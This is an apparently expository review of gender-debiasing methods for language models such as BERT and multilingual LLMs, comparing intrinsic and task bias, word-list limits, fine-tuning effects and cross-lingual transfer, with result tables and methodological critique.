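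$$\text{CF} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl\lvert P(\hat{y} = y_i \mid x_i) - P(\hat{y} = y_i \mid x_i') \bigr\rvert$$

If changing "she" to "he" in a biography lowers the probability of "nurse" from 0.80 to 0.75, that biography contributes 0.05 to the counterfactual score. This score isolates the effect of the swapped words, while the true-positive gap compares different people, whose biographies may differ in many ways. Zero is ideal for both measures.

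The true-positive gaps, with the reported error margins, were:

| Task and model | Original | Context-Debias | Scrubbed data | Swapped data | Context-Debias and swapped data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, BERT | 0.135 ± 0.03 | 0.140 ± 0.03 | 0.125 ± 0.02 | 0.122 ± 0.02 | 0.122 ± 0.03 |
| Occupations, ALBERT | 0.138 ± 0.02 | 0.137 ± 0.02 | 0.127 ± 0.01 | 0.121 ± 0.02 | 0.116 ± 0.02 |
| Toxicity, BERT | 0.044 ± 0.02 | 0.047 ± 0.02 | 0.026 ± 0.02 | 0.027 ± 0.01 | 0.031 ± 0.01 |
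| Toxicity, ALBERT | 0.077 ± 0.04 | 0.064 ± 0.02 | 0.032 ± 0.02 | 0.037 ± 0.02 | 0.023 ± 0.01 |

The counterfactual scores were:

| Task and model | Original | Context-Debias | Scrubbed data | Swapped data | Context-Debias and swapped data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, BERT | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Occupations, ALBERT | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Toxicity, BERT | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
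| Toxicity, ALBERT | 0.143 | 0.137 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

On its own, Context-Debias hardly changed either measure. Its largest effect on the true-positive gap was a reduction of 0.013, well within the error margins. It also did not reduce the gap in false positives, the share of harmless comments that the system flags as toxic. For BERT, this gap was 0.118 originally, 0.128 after Context-Debias and 0.065 with swapped data.

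Swapping cut the counterfactual score by more than 80% in every case. This is expected, because swapping trains the system to give both versions of a text the same answer. The true-positive gap also shrank in all four cases, but this effect is less certain because the error margins overlap, and for occupations the reduction was only about a tenth.

A small gap can also mean that the system has stopped working, because a system that calls every comment toxic has no gap. BERT's smallest true-positive gap for toxic comments was 0.014, with Context-Debias and scrubbed data. But its accuracy on comments about women fell from about 0.90 to 0.70, with an error margin of 0.22, which suggests that some of the training runs failed.

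### Seven models and three tasks

In *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022), Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, two of whom had developed Context-Debias, ran a broader test. They applied the recommended version of Context-Debias to seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, using news commentary and the default settings. For comparison, they tested counterfactual data augmentation and dropout regularisation.

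Their first task was again to predict occupations from biographies, this time with 28 occupations. The second was to judge how similar two sentences are. A fair system should rate "A nurse is walking" as equally similar to "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking". The third was natural language inference, with bias measured as the difference in the share of correct "neutral" answers between sentences about women and sentences about men.

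All three debiasing methods reduced intrinsic bias, as measured by three scores based on word predictions. After fine-tuning, bias mostly fell in the similarity task but rose in the other two tasks. For one of the smaller versions of BERT, Context-Debias reduced bias on all three intrinsic scores but increased it on all three tasks.

The result for natural language inference need not contradict Kaneko and Bollegala's finding that Context-Debias made BERT more likely to answer "neutral". Their test measures the share of neutral answers, while the other measures the difference in that share between sentences about women and sentences about men. For example, if the share rose from 80% to 86% for sentences about women and from 82% to 92% for sentences about men, both shares would improve, but the difference between them would triple from 2 to 6 percentage points.

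They then used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare how the intrinsic and task measures rank the seven original models and their 21 debiased versions. A $\tau$ of 1 means two rankings agree on every pair of models, and 0 means they agree on half. Before fine-tuning, the nine combinations of measures gave values from −0.20 to 0.53, and only two were statistically significant. All three values for the biography task were slightly negative. A developer who chose between two of these models by intrinsic bias would therefore have had no better than an even chance of picking the fairer one for this task.

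### Do the lists miss the words that matter?

If the listed words are rare in the task's texts or unimportant for its decisions, changing their embeddings would have little effect. The conjecture by Tokpo and colleagues about short lists would then explain these weak results, but they did not count the listed words in either dataset.

The design of the biography task makes the conjecture plausible. Bias-in-Bios takes the correct occupation from the first sentence of each biography and gives the system only the rest, so the word "nurse" is missing from the text the system sees in a nurse's biography. Kaneko and colleagues illustrate the task with an invented nurse's biography that mentions surgery, patient support and diabetes. None of these words is among the stereotype words that Tokpo and colleagues printed from the Context-Debias list.

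*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) provides indirect evidence from a task where the listed words do matter. Hate speech detectors often flag harmless sentences because they contain words like "Muslim". Jin and colleagues trained a detector with a penalty on the influence of 25 such terms, then fine-tuned it on new examples without the penalty. When the new examples came from the same dataset, the differences in false-positive rates between groups added up to 10.0, compared with 17.7 without the penalty in the first stage. The effect of a word list can therefore survive fine-tuning, at least when the listed words are central to the task and the data stay similar.

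The benefit was smaller with a different dataset. For a detector trained on posts from the social network Gab and then on the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the total was 6.9 with the penalty and 8.3 without it, compared with 11.5 for a detector trained only on Stormfront. Most of the improvement came from the additional training on Gab, and the penalty's effect was within the error margins.

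Jin and colleagues found that the penalty on listed words did not work for gender bias, so for gender they used adversarial training, which makes gender hard to predict from the model's internal representations. They debiased a model on biographies, then fine-tuned it for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 when they followed the same steps without debiasing. But a model fine-tuned directly for coreference had a smaller gap than either, at 8.0 points.

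Longer lists of stereotyped words would also not stop a system from learning bias from gendered words. The probe by Tokpo and colleagues showed that Context-Debias leaves words such as "she" and "he" easy to tell apart. If most surgeons in the training data are men, a system can learn to treat "she" as evidence against "surgeon", even if the embedding of "surgeon" is neutral. This could explain why the counterfactual score, which depends on swapping gendered words, hardly changed.

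### Does fine-tuning bring the bias back?

A second explanation is that debiased models relearn the bias from the task data. Kaneko and colleagues measured task bias every 500 steps of fine-tuning, up to 5,500 steps, in two models and their debiased versions. Task bias rose on all three tasks in both the original and the debiased models. The researchers conclude that debiased models relearn bias from the task texts and their correct answers.

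These curves are weaker evidence than they look. A classifier that has learned nothing about occupations identifies few surgeons of either gender, so the gap between its true-positive rates for men and women starts near zero and can grow simply because it learns the task. In some cases the debiased models were also more biased than the originals early in fine-tuning, which relearning alone does not explain.

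Kaneko and colleagues also found that bias increased in more models on datasets with a greater imbalance between feminine and masculine words. But they used only three datasets, and the most imbalanced was also the largest, so the effect of imbalance is hard to separate from that of longer training.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* by removing pretraining. They replaced RoBERTa's parameters with random ones and trained it on biographies. Its gaps across 28 occupations still closely matched those of the pretrained model (a correlation of 0.93). If similar gaps appear without pretraining, even a perfect word list could do little to prevent them.

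They also applied SentenceDebias to the pretrained model. The model's measured intrinsic bias fell, but the system was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she". In a regression, a 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies within an occupation corresponded to a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true-positive rates. The reduction in intrinsic bias that SentenceDebias achieved for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

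Pretraining mattered more for detecting toxic comments than for predicting occupations. The pretrained and random models had less similar patterns of bias in the toxicity task (a correlation of 0.64). The pretrained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and deleting every mention of such terms from the task data removed this pattern only in the random model. Debiasing before fine-tuning may therefore have more room to help in detecting toxic comments.

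Steed and colleagues found that balancing the number of women's and men's biographies in each occupation hardly changed the gaps. The true-positive gaps that Tokpo and colleagues measured for occupations also changed little after swapping. Swapping did greatly improve the counterfactual score, which Steed and colleagues did not use, so the apparent disagreement between the two papers about the value of changing the task data seems to come from their different measures.

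### Does gender information survive the debiasing?

Another possibility is that the task system uses gender information that remains after debiasing, including in the listed words. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested a similar idea, but they debiased the task data instead of the pretrained model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies, then kept its representations fixed and retrained only the final classification layer on the original, unbalanced data. If bias returns, the representations must still contain information that supports it.

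Orgad and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gap in true-positive rate between women and men. This correlation was 0.76 with the original training data. Training on an equal number of women and men in each occupation reduced it to 0.32, but retraining the final layer brought it back to 0.70. A probe could also extract gender from the representations almost as easily as before the debiasing, which they call superficial.

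In another run, they left the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the final layer, using balanced data. The correlation was just 0.15, even though the representations still contained gender information. Surviving gender information is therefore not enough to make a system biased, because using it must also help the system fit the task data. Relearning and survival partly overlap as explanations, since a classifier can learn a bias from its data much more easily if gender is still easy to extract.

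### Do the measures capture different things?

Intrinsic scores might also fail to predict task bias because they measure different embeddings from those used in the task. The version of SEAT that Tokpo and colleagues used compares the embeddings of individual words. A text classifier usually works from a single embedding for the whole text. Kaneko and colleagues, for example, used the embedding of a marker at the start of the text. Token-level Context-Debias does not penalise gender associations in that embedding.

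Orgad and colleagues found that the choice of intrinsic measure makes a large difference. In the coreference task, how easily a probe could extract gender accounted for 82% of the variation in the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, compared with 25% for a contextual version of the association test behind SEAT. In occupation prediction, each measure accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the correlation score above, although the probe's share rose to 30% after they retrained the final layer.

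Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, used the same measure of occupational bias before and after adapting large generative models to a task. The two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94. However, the researchers adapted the models with prompts instead of fine-tuning, so the parameters did not change. Intrinsic and task bias can therefore match closely, but the study does not show whether this is because of the shared measure or the absence of fine-tuning.

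*The Birth of Bias* (2022) examines an LSTM, an older type of language model, in which gender information was concentrated in a small part of the input embeddings. Manipulating the bias there also changed bias in a later task.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The lists miss the task's vocabulary | Adding that vocabulary to the lists narrows the task gap |
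| Fine-tuning relearns the bias | Debiased words regain their gender associations during fine-tuning |
| Gender information survives | The gap remains even if fine-tuning cannot change the debiased embeddings |
| The measures capture different things | A measure closer to the task predicts the gap better than SEAT does |

To test the conjecture by Tokpo and colleagues, one could find the words that most influence the occupation classifier and occur much more often in one gender's biographies. One could then run Context-Debias with the original target list, with these words added, and with an equal number of unrelated words of similar frequency added instead. If only the influential words narrowed the gap, missing words would be part of the problem. The unrelated words are needed as a control because a longer list also means more training.

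Measuring the added words again after fine-tuning would test whether the system had relearned their associations with gender. If those associations had disappeared and then returned, the lists would have worked but the effect would not have lasted. If the associations stayed low and the gap remained, the system would have to be using other information.

Keeping the debiased embeddings fixed during fine-tuning would help to show whether the remaining bias survived debiasing or was relearned afterwards, but it can harm the system. When Jin and colleagues froze the model after debiasing, bias fell in one transfer between hate speech datasets and rose in the other, while overall performance dropped in both. They suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the task and so relies on simple, misleading cues.

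### The cost of covering more words

If longer lists did help, they might also harm performance more. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) argue in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* that standard tests underestimate how much debiasing harms performance, because many test examples contain no word that debiasing targets. They applied Context-Debias to a smaller version of BERT during fine-tuning on the nine tasks of GLUE, a common language-understanding benchmark, and scored the examples with feminine, masculine and occupational words separately.

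Averaged over the nine tasks, performance fell by 0.30 points across all examples, by 0.63 on those with feminine words, and by 0.52 on those with masculine or occupational words. On three tasks, Context-Debias appeared to improve the overall score but lowered the score on examples with feminine words.

Counterfactual data augmentation swaps gendered words but not occupational ones. Its average loss on examples with occupational words was 1.09 points, almost the same as its overall loss of 1.03. This is what we would expect if the side effects of debiasing occur mainly in text that contains listed words. The experiment did not measure bias, so it does not show whether the fairness benefits are concentrated there too.

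The differences are small and come without error margins. Some groups are also tiny, and in one task only six examples contain an occupational word. The word counts are suspicious too, because they imply that 98% of the examples in a question-answering task contain a masculine word. The search may have found "he" inside words like "the". If so, the masculine group is almost the same as the full test set, and the feminine group may include many examples with no feminine word.

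### Other subject areas

Gender associations differ between subject areas, so a list that suits news may not suit medicine. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, Chaloner and Maldonado (2019) ran the same association tests on static embeddings from news, Twitter, biomedical papers in the PubMed database, and Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of feminine and masculine pronouns. A positive effect size means the association follows the stereotype, such as linking careers with men and family with women, and an asterisk marks statistical significance. The PubMed embeddings were trained on either the two or the thirty words around each word, and each version has its own column.

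| Test | News | Twitter | PubMed, 2 words | PubMed, 30 words | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.37* | 1.31* | −0.42 | 0.67 | 1.44* |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.02* | 0.65 | −1.40 | −1.20 | 1.04 |
| Science and arts | 1.25* | 0.74 | −0.98 | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| Intelligence and appearance | 0.98* | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.36 | −0.64 |
| Strength and weakness | 0.89* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.72* | 0.77* |

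All five stereotypes appeared in the news embeddings, but only one appeared in the Twitter embeddings. In the PubMed embeddings, the association of mathematics with men was strongly reversed. The Wikipedia results are less reliable because the collection is small and lacks many of the test words, including 21 of the 25 words for intelligence.

Some of the differences may arise because words change meaning between subjects. The arts words include "novel", which usually means "new" in a biomedical paper, and the mathematics words include "addition", which often occurs in the phrase "in addition". A low score in PubMed may therefore be due to unsuitable test words rather than an absence of bias in the text.

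Context-Debias would have the same problem. Its masculine attribute words include "host", the counterpart of "hostess". In medical text, a host is usually an organism that carries a parasite or virus. If someone ran the method on medical papers with the existing lists, the averaged vector for "host" would mainly reflect this meaning, and training would push "nurse" away from it. Debiasing with news commentary instead would avoid this, but the drift penalty would then preserve the model's knowledge of news rather than medicine.

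Chaloner and Maldonado also propose a way to find stereotypes specific to a subject. They group a corpus's words into clusters by similarity, then pick the most masculine and most feminine words in each cluster. In the news embeddings, one cluster about food had "juicy steaks" on the masculine side and "cupcakes" on the feminine side. Researchers could add such words to a target list. However, the high effect sizes reported for these clusters, up to 1.97 out of a possible 2, are not independent evidence of bias, because the method selects words for the same association that the test then measures.

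No known study moves Context-Debias from one subject area to another. Researchers still use news commentary as a debiasing corpus, for example in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026). The 2022 experiments by Kaneko and colleagues do cross subject areas, debiasing models with news commentary and testing them on biographies. But they did not compare this with debiasing on biographies, so a mismatch between the two kinds of text could also have contributed to the weak results.

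## Does debiasing built on word lists carry over to other languages?

English word lists don't cover German or French words. A developer could build new lists in the other language, or debias a multilingual model in English and hope that the effect spreads through the parameters its languages share. Researchers have tried both with related methods, but no known study tests Context-Debias itself outside English, so the evidence on whether it carries over to other languages is indirect.

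### Why a list cannot simply be translated

"Teacher" and "nurse" are neutral words in English, but German has masculine and feminine forms for most occupations, such as "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin" for "teacher". The feminine form is gendered by definition, like "actress", so it belongs with the attribute words. The German attribute list in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Reusens, Borchert et al., 2023) contains such pairs for teachers, nurses, doctors and lawyers. Translation can therefore move an occupation from the target list to the attribute list. Combining a translated English target list with this attribute list would put many words on both, and the objective would contradict itself for those words, as it does for "maid".

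Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, showed how these forms can defeat a bias measure. They chose 60 occupations from US workforce statistics and put them into sentences such as "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work". They then calculated how much the occupation raises or lowers the probability of "mother", using the same log ratio as LPBS. In the German version, the mother is a "Feuerwehrfrau" and a father would be a "Feuerwehrmann". The average associations in English and German versions of BERT were:

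| Occupations | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English scores follow the workforce statistics, but the German ones are almost the same for all three groups. German occupation nouns already mark the person's gender, so the score mostly reflects grammatical agreement. Bartl and colleagues reduced the English bias by fine-tuning on gender-swapped text, but reported no such result for German because the measure did not work in that language.

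Grammatical gender also affects words that have nothing to do with people. The French word "table" is feminine, so it occurs with feminine articles and adjectives, as "femme" (woman) does. Bartl and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, which found that nouns of the same grammatical gender lie closer together in static embeddings. The study also found that hard debiasing was ineffective in German and Italian.

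A made-up example shows how social and grammatical gender can interfere. Suppose each word has two coordinates, the first for social gender and the second for grammatical gender, with "homme" (man) = (1, 1), "femme" (woman) = (−1, −1) and "table" = (0, −1). The difference between "homme" and "femme" points along both axes, so "table" appears feminine. Subtracting its component in that direction leaves (0.5, −0.5), which gives "table" a masculine social component it did not have before. Removing the grammatical axis from the difference first leaves only the social axis, on which "table" is already neutral.

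*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) uses nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of French and Spanish to find the grammatical gender direction in contextual embeddings. The simplest of its three methods, which subtracts the average embedding of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine nouns, worked best. Removing this direction reduced the gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns by 93% on average, while pairs of occupational words such as "acteur" and "actrice" kept 82% of their gap.

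Xiao and Li do not make it entirely clear what these percentages measure. In one passage, they measure the gap along the direction they have just removed, where every word would score zero. In another, they use a separate direction for social gender, which makes more sense. They also do not test whether stereotypes can then be removed. The gap between "acteur" and "actrice" may include stereotypes as well as the legitimate difference in meaning, so preserving it is not evidence of fairness.

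Xiao and Li's comparison of contexts is relevant to Context-Debias, which averages each attribute word over ordinary news sentences. Short, neutral template sentences removed slightly more of the gap between inanimate nouns than Wikipedia sentences did in all six combinations of language and model. But the templates gave the better balance between removing that gap and preserving the occupational gap in only three of the six, so the advantage of templates is less consistent than they suggest.

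### Generic masculines, ambiguous pronouns and local stereotypes

In many languages, the masculine form of an occupation also serves as the generic one. A Dutch "directeur" can be a director of any gender, while a "directrice" is always a woman. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books and tested how it represents such words. They trained a classifier to separate feminine from masculine words, then applied it to occupations in sentences such as "De vrouw is een directeur" ("The woman is a director").

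For occupations held mostly by men, the classifier placed generic forms such as "directeur" on the feminine side in only 9% of sentences about women, compared with 83% for explicitly feminine forms such as "directrice". The model therefore usually represented "directeur" as masculine even when the sentence was about a woman. For occupations held mostly by women, the figures were 60% for generic forms and 97% for feminine ones. Klein and colleagues trained the model on only about 26 million words, so a larger model might make better use of the context.

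It is unclear whether the Dutch word "directeur" (director) belongs on the target list or the attribute list in Context-Debias. Training would weaken its association with men if it were on the target list, which suits its generic use. On the attribute list, it would help define masculinity, and the method would do nothing to make it neutral. The right choice may also depend on the region. Klein and colleagues describe a preference for generic forms in the Netherlands, whereas feminine forms are more common and accepted in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

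Pronouns are also hard to translate. The Dutch "zij" means both "she" and "they", and "haar" means both "her" and "hair", so Klein and colleagues left both out when they adapted an English list. This removed the pairs corresponding to he/she, him/her and his/her, which are among the most frequent gendered words in English. They cite Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020), who suspected that this ambiguity was why debiasing removed less bias in Dutch. Zhou and Lu (2025) point out in *Bias Beyond English* that Indonesian has no he/she pair, because "dia" means both.

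A target list correctly translated from English would cover the stereotypes that the two languages share but may miss local ones. CrowS-Pairs reflects stereotypes in the United States, and Klein and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which some of its sentences could not be translated into other languages. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) contrasts two earlier findings about static embeddings. One is that aligning the embeddings of two languages can carry biases from one to the other, and the other is that social biases vary between languages and call for language-specific debiasing.

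### Building lists in the new language

To build their lists, Reusens and colleagues translated English attribute words into French, German and Dutch where the translations kept the relation between the words, then asked a native speaker of each language for additions. They acknowledge that the lists are incomplete. The lists also contain errors, such as the English words "brother" and "sister" in the French list. They tried to exclude words with several meanings, but the Dutch list includes "zij" and "haar", which both have more than one.

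Machine translation reduces the work of making word lists for other languages. In *Multiple-Debias*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used DeepL to translate English lists into Chinese, German, Spanish and Japanese, and checked the Chinese and German lists by hand. They then applied counterfactual data augmentation to Wikipedia text in these four languages and English, and trained two multilingual models on the result, multilingual BERT (which Google had trained on Wikipedia in many languages) and XLM-RoBERTa.

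The gender bias scores come from a machine-translated version of CrowS-Pairs. The table shows their average distance from the ideal score of 50 across the four languages other than English.

| Model | Original | Monolingual augmentation | Multilingual augmentation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 4.71 | 9.97 | 4.85 | 2.66 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 6.96 | 3.20 | 4.73 | 2.49 |

Augmentation with the translated lists did not help multilingual BERT on average. It helped XLM-RoBERTa, but less than the monolingual version did. The full method did better in both models, but it also uses prompts to elicit biased continuations and then lowers their probability, so the improvement is not evidence that the translated lists worked. Liang, Zeng and colleagues also trained each version with a single random seed, so part of the difference between versions may be chance.

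### Debiasing in one language and testing in another

If debiasing a multilingual model in one language also reduced bias in others, those languages would not need their own word lists. To test this, Reusens and colleagues debiased multilingual BERT separately in English, French, German and Dutch, then measured bias in each version in all four languages. They compared five methods, including dropout regularisation and three that used the attribute lists: SentenceDebias, iterative nullspace projection and counterfactual data augmentation.

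They measured bias related to gender, race and religion with three random samples of 40 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs. They used an existing French translation and had the samples translated into German and Dutch. The bias score is again the distance from 50. On average across all 16 language combinations, SentenceDebias reduced the score by 13.21%, dropout by 10.21% and nullspace projection by 1.11%. Data augmentation increased it by 0.16%.

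These averages include the four cases where the debiasing and test languages were the same. Recalculating from the published scores gives a reduction with SentenceDebias of about 15% when the languages differed and 8% when they matched. Reusens and colleagues attribute this difference to overcompensation, in which debiasing pushes a score past 50, so that the model prefers the less stereotypical sentences.

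The gender scores for SentenceDebias illustrate this. The table shows the CrowS-Pairs percentages themselves, not their distances from 50.

| Test language | Original | Debiased in English | Debiased in French | Debiased in German | Debiased in Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 49.2 | 47.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| French | 50.8 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| German | 60.9 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
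| Dutch | 56.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 47.1 |

Debiasing in French moved the French score from 50.8 to 46.7, which counts as an increase in bias because the distance from 50 rose from 0.8 to 3.3. Debiasing in Dutch also moved the Dutch score further past 50 than debiasing in any other language did. German had the highest original score, which left room for a strong effect.

Reusens and colleagues suggest that grammatical gender in French and German may make debiasing stronger. When they tested in French or German, however, debiasing in German worked best and debiasing in French worked worst across all methods and kinds of bias. Both languages have grammatical gender, so it alone cannot explain these opposite results.

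Data augmentation also varied more than its average shows. According to the published scores, it increased the overall bias score by about 21% when done in English and reduced it by about 15% when done in Dutch. Dropout was also most effective in Dutch, which had the least text in the model's original training. Reusens and colleagues suggest that extra training helps most in such a language because the model learns more of the language as well as less biased associations. Dropout uses no word lists, so the quality of the Dutch list cannot explain dropout's result.

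### How little 40 sentence pairs can show

Reusens and colleagues chose 40 pairs because scores on samples of this size correlated well with scores on the full benchmark, but that correlation does not make small differences reliable. The published percentages imply 40 pairs for each kind of bias, or 120 gender pairs across the three samples, so the overcompensation in French, from 50.8 to 46.7, amounts to about five pairs.

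Measuring bias as the distance from 50 can also make an unbiased model look biased. A model that chose at random between the two sentences in each pair would still score an average of about 6.3 points from 50 on samples of 40 pairs, because chance deviations in either direction count as bias. Before debiasing, the English score averaged 6.11 over the three kinds of bias, so there was no measurable bias to remove. The small increases after debiasing in English may therefore be noise.

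The gender results for German are more convincing. The score fell from 60.9 to between 50.0 and 53.4, whichever language Reusens and colleagues used for debiasing. They used the same sentences before and after, which reduces noise in the comparison. But English SentenceDebias changed the preferred sentence in a net total of only about 11 pairs, and they tested all four versions on the same pairs.

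### A shared space for several languages

The same method hardly transferred between languages in a newer model. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, applied SentenceDebias and nullspace projection to Aya-expanse-8B, a multilingual generative model. They reused the word lists and sentence samples from Reusens and colleagues.

They suspected that the languages were poorly aligned inside the model. When they plotted the embeddings of 100 sentences in four languages, the embeddings clustered by language instead of by meaning. A gender direction estimated from English sentences may therefore correspond only weakly to gender in Dutch sentences.

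Their solution is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it on about 153,000 sentences from TED talks that were available in all four languages. One encoder, shared by the languages, compresses the embedding of a sentence to 128 numbers. Each language has its own decoder, which turns those numbers back into an embedding. For a sentence $x$ and its translation $y$, the training loss is

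$$L = L(x \to x) + L(y \to y) + L(x \to y) + L(y \to x)$$

Each term measures the error in reconstructing the sentence on the right from the compressed version of the one on the left. The last two terms push the encoder to give translations similar numbers, because the French decoder must reconstruct a French sentence from its English counterpart. Peng and colleagues then estimated the bias directions in this shared space, removed them, and decoded the result.

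The table shows the results of debiasing in English, as the average distance from 50 for gender, race and religion.

| Test language | Original | SentenceDebias | SentenceDebias, shared space | Nullspace projection | Nullspace projection, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 11.39 | 10.00 | 13.61 | 7.50 |
| French | 16.94 | 16.11 | 9.44 | 15.28 | 10.56 |
| German | 11.39 | 11.67 | 6.94 | 13.33 | 6.67 |
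| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.11 | 7.78 | 16.67 | 5.83 |

Ordinary SentenceDebias barely changed the scores for French, German or Dutch. In the shared space, it roughly halved the Dutch score and reduced the French score by 44%. This is consistent with poor alignment having prevented the transfer.

The experiment has no control in which sentences pass through the autoencoder without debiasing. Compression to 128 numbers may itself discard information that separates a stereotypical sentence from its counterpart. The lowest scores in the table are also close to the 6.3 points that random choice would produce on a sample of 40 pairs, so they could mean either that the bias has gone or that the model can no longer tell the sentences apart. Peng and colleagues found only small losses on three English-language tasks, but they did not report similar tests in French, German or Dutch.

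Peng and colleagues consider a score above 62.5%, or a distance of more than 12.5 points from 50%, significant for a sample of 40 pairs. By this standard, the original model was significantly biased in English, French and Dutch but not in German. The threshold is only a rough guide here, because they calculated it for a single sample and the scores in the table are averages over several.

### Less closely related languages

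English, French, German and Dutch are related and share an alphabet. Zhou and Lu instead tested transfer from English to Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian. They debiased XLM-RoBERTa with English Wikipedia text and measured bias on 1,042 pairs from CrowS-Pairs, which they translated by machine. The reductions, averaged over gender, race, nationality and religion, were:

| Method | English | Chinese | Russian | Thai | Indonesian |
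|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentenceDebias | 22.4% | 38.0% | 23.9% | 34.3% | 22.9% |
| Data augmentation | 12.7% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Dropout | 9.6% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |

Data augmentation and dropout, which both retrain the model, had their largest effect in English. In most of the other languages, the effect was a third to a half as large. SentenceDebias worked at least as well in the other languages as in English. Zhou and Lu suggest that a bias direction estimated in English is close to the corresponding direction in other languages.

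Their bias score allows another explanation. Let $PS(s)$ be the total log probability that the CrowS-Pairs procedure calculates for a sentence $s$. For a pair $s_k$ and $\bar{s}_k$, the score is

$$NBS = \frac{1}{W} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \bigl\lvert PS(s_k) - PS(\bar{s}_k) \bigr\rvert$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $W$ is the average size of the log probabilities across all the languages. The vertical bars discard the direction of the preference. A model that preferred the stereotypical sentence in half of the pairs and the other sentence in the rest would score 50% on CrowS-Pairs, but it could still have a high score here.

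Any change that makes the model less sensitive to the difference between two sentences lowers the score, whether or not that difference involves a stereotype. Removing a prominent direction from the last layer could lower the score this way in every language. One could test this by removing an unrelated direction of similar prominence and checking whether the score falls as much.

The score can also be low because a model does not understand the language. Zhou and Lu give this explanation for the low Thai score of another model, Qwen 2.5, which they say lacks proper support for Thai.

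### Side effects in the other language

Debiasing a model in English can reduce its bias in another language but also make it worse at using that language. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) measured both effects in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. They excluded three of their seven generative models because these often answered in the wrong language. They fine-tuned the other four on curated English data, without attribute or target lists, and evaluated them in up to 20 languages, depending on the test.

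One dataset, Panda, has 95,000 sentences written to counter bias. Fine-tuning on it nearly always reduced bias in the other languages on all three benchmarks, but it also made the models much worse at answering questions, continuing a text in the language of the prompt, and varying their wording. Training on a second dataset of 1,100 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, reduced bias on all the benchmarks only in the two Aya models. Their answers became more varied but less fluent.

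Neplenbroek and colleagues also studied detoxification, which aims to stop a model from producing insults, threats and similar text. In one example, a Llama model gave a toxic answer to a German prompt. After detoxification in English, its answer was harmless but written in English instead of German. Detoxification transferred better to languages with more text on the web, except in the Aya models. For debiasing, this relationship was statistically significant in only one model, perhaps because the benchmark covered few languages.

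They recommend debiasing a model in the language people will use it in. This is harder in languages with few resources, and *Efficient Gender Debiasing of Pre-trained Indic Language Models* (2022) notes that researchers have done less work on such languages and on languages with grammatical gender.

### Context-Debias in a multilingual model

Kaneko and Bollegala tested Context-Debias with English word lists, news commentary and benchmarks. In their 2023 study of how debiasing affects performance, Kaneko and colleagues acknowledged not testing the methods in languages such as Spanish and Russian, where grammar makes it hard to swap genders. In Russian, for example, changing "he spoke" to "she spoke" also means changing the verb. Context-Debias avoids this difficulty because it does not rewrite sentences, but it would still need attribute words that represent social rather than grammatical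 gender.

If Context-Debias were run on multilingual BERT with English word lists, the debiasing loss would contain no German words. Training could still change how the model represents "Krankenpfleger" (nurse) through shared parameters, as it can for an unlisted English word. The results for SentenceDebias suggest that English and German share some gender information in this model. But Context-Debias, unlike SentenceDebias, retrains the model. So do data augmentation and dropout, and their effects on other languages were smaller or less consistent.

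The drift penalty would also apply only to English, because it covers only the sentences extracted for attribute words. Nothing in the loss function would stop training from damaging the model's German, and the declines that Neplenbroek and colleagues found after English fine-tuning show that this is a real risk.

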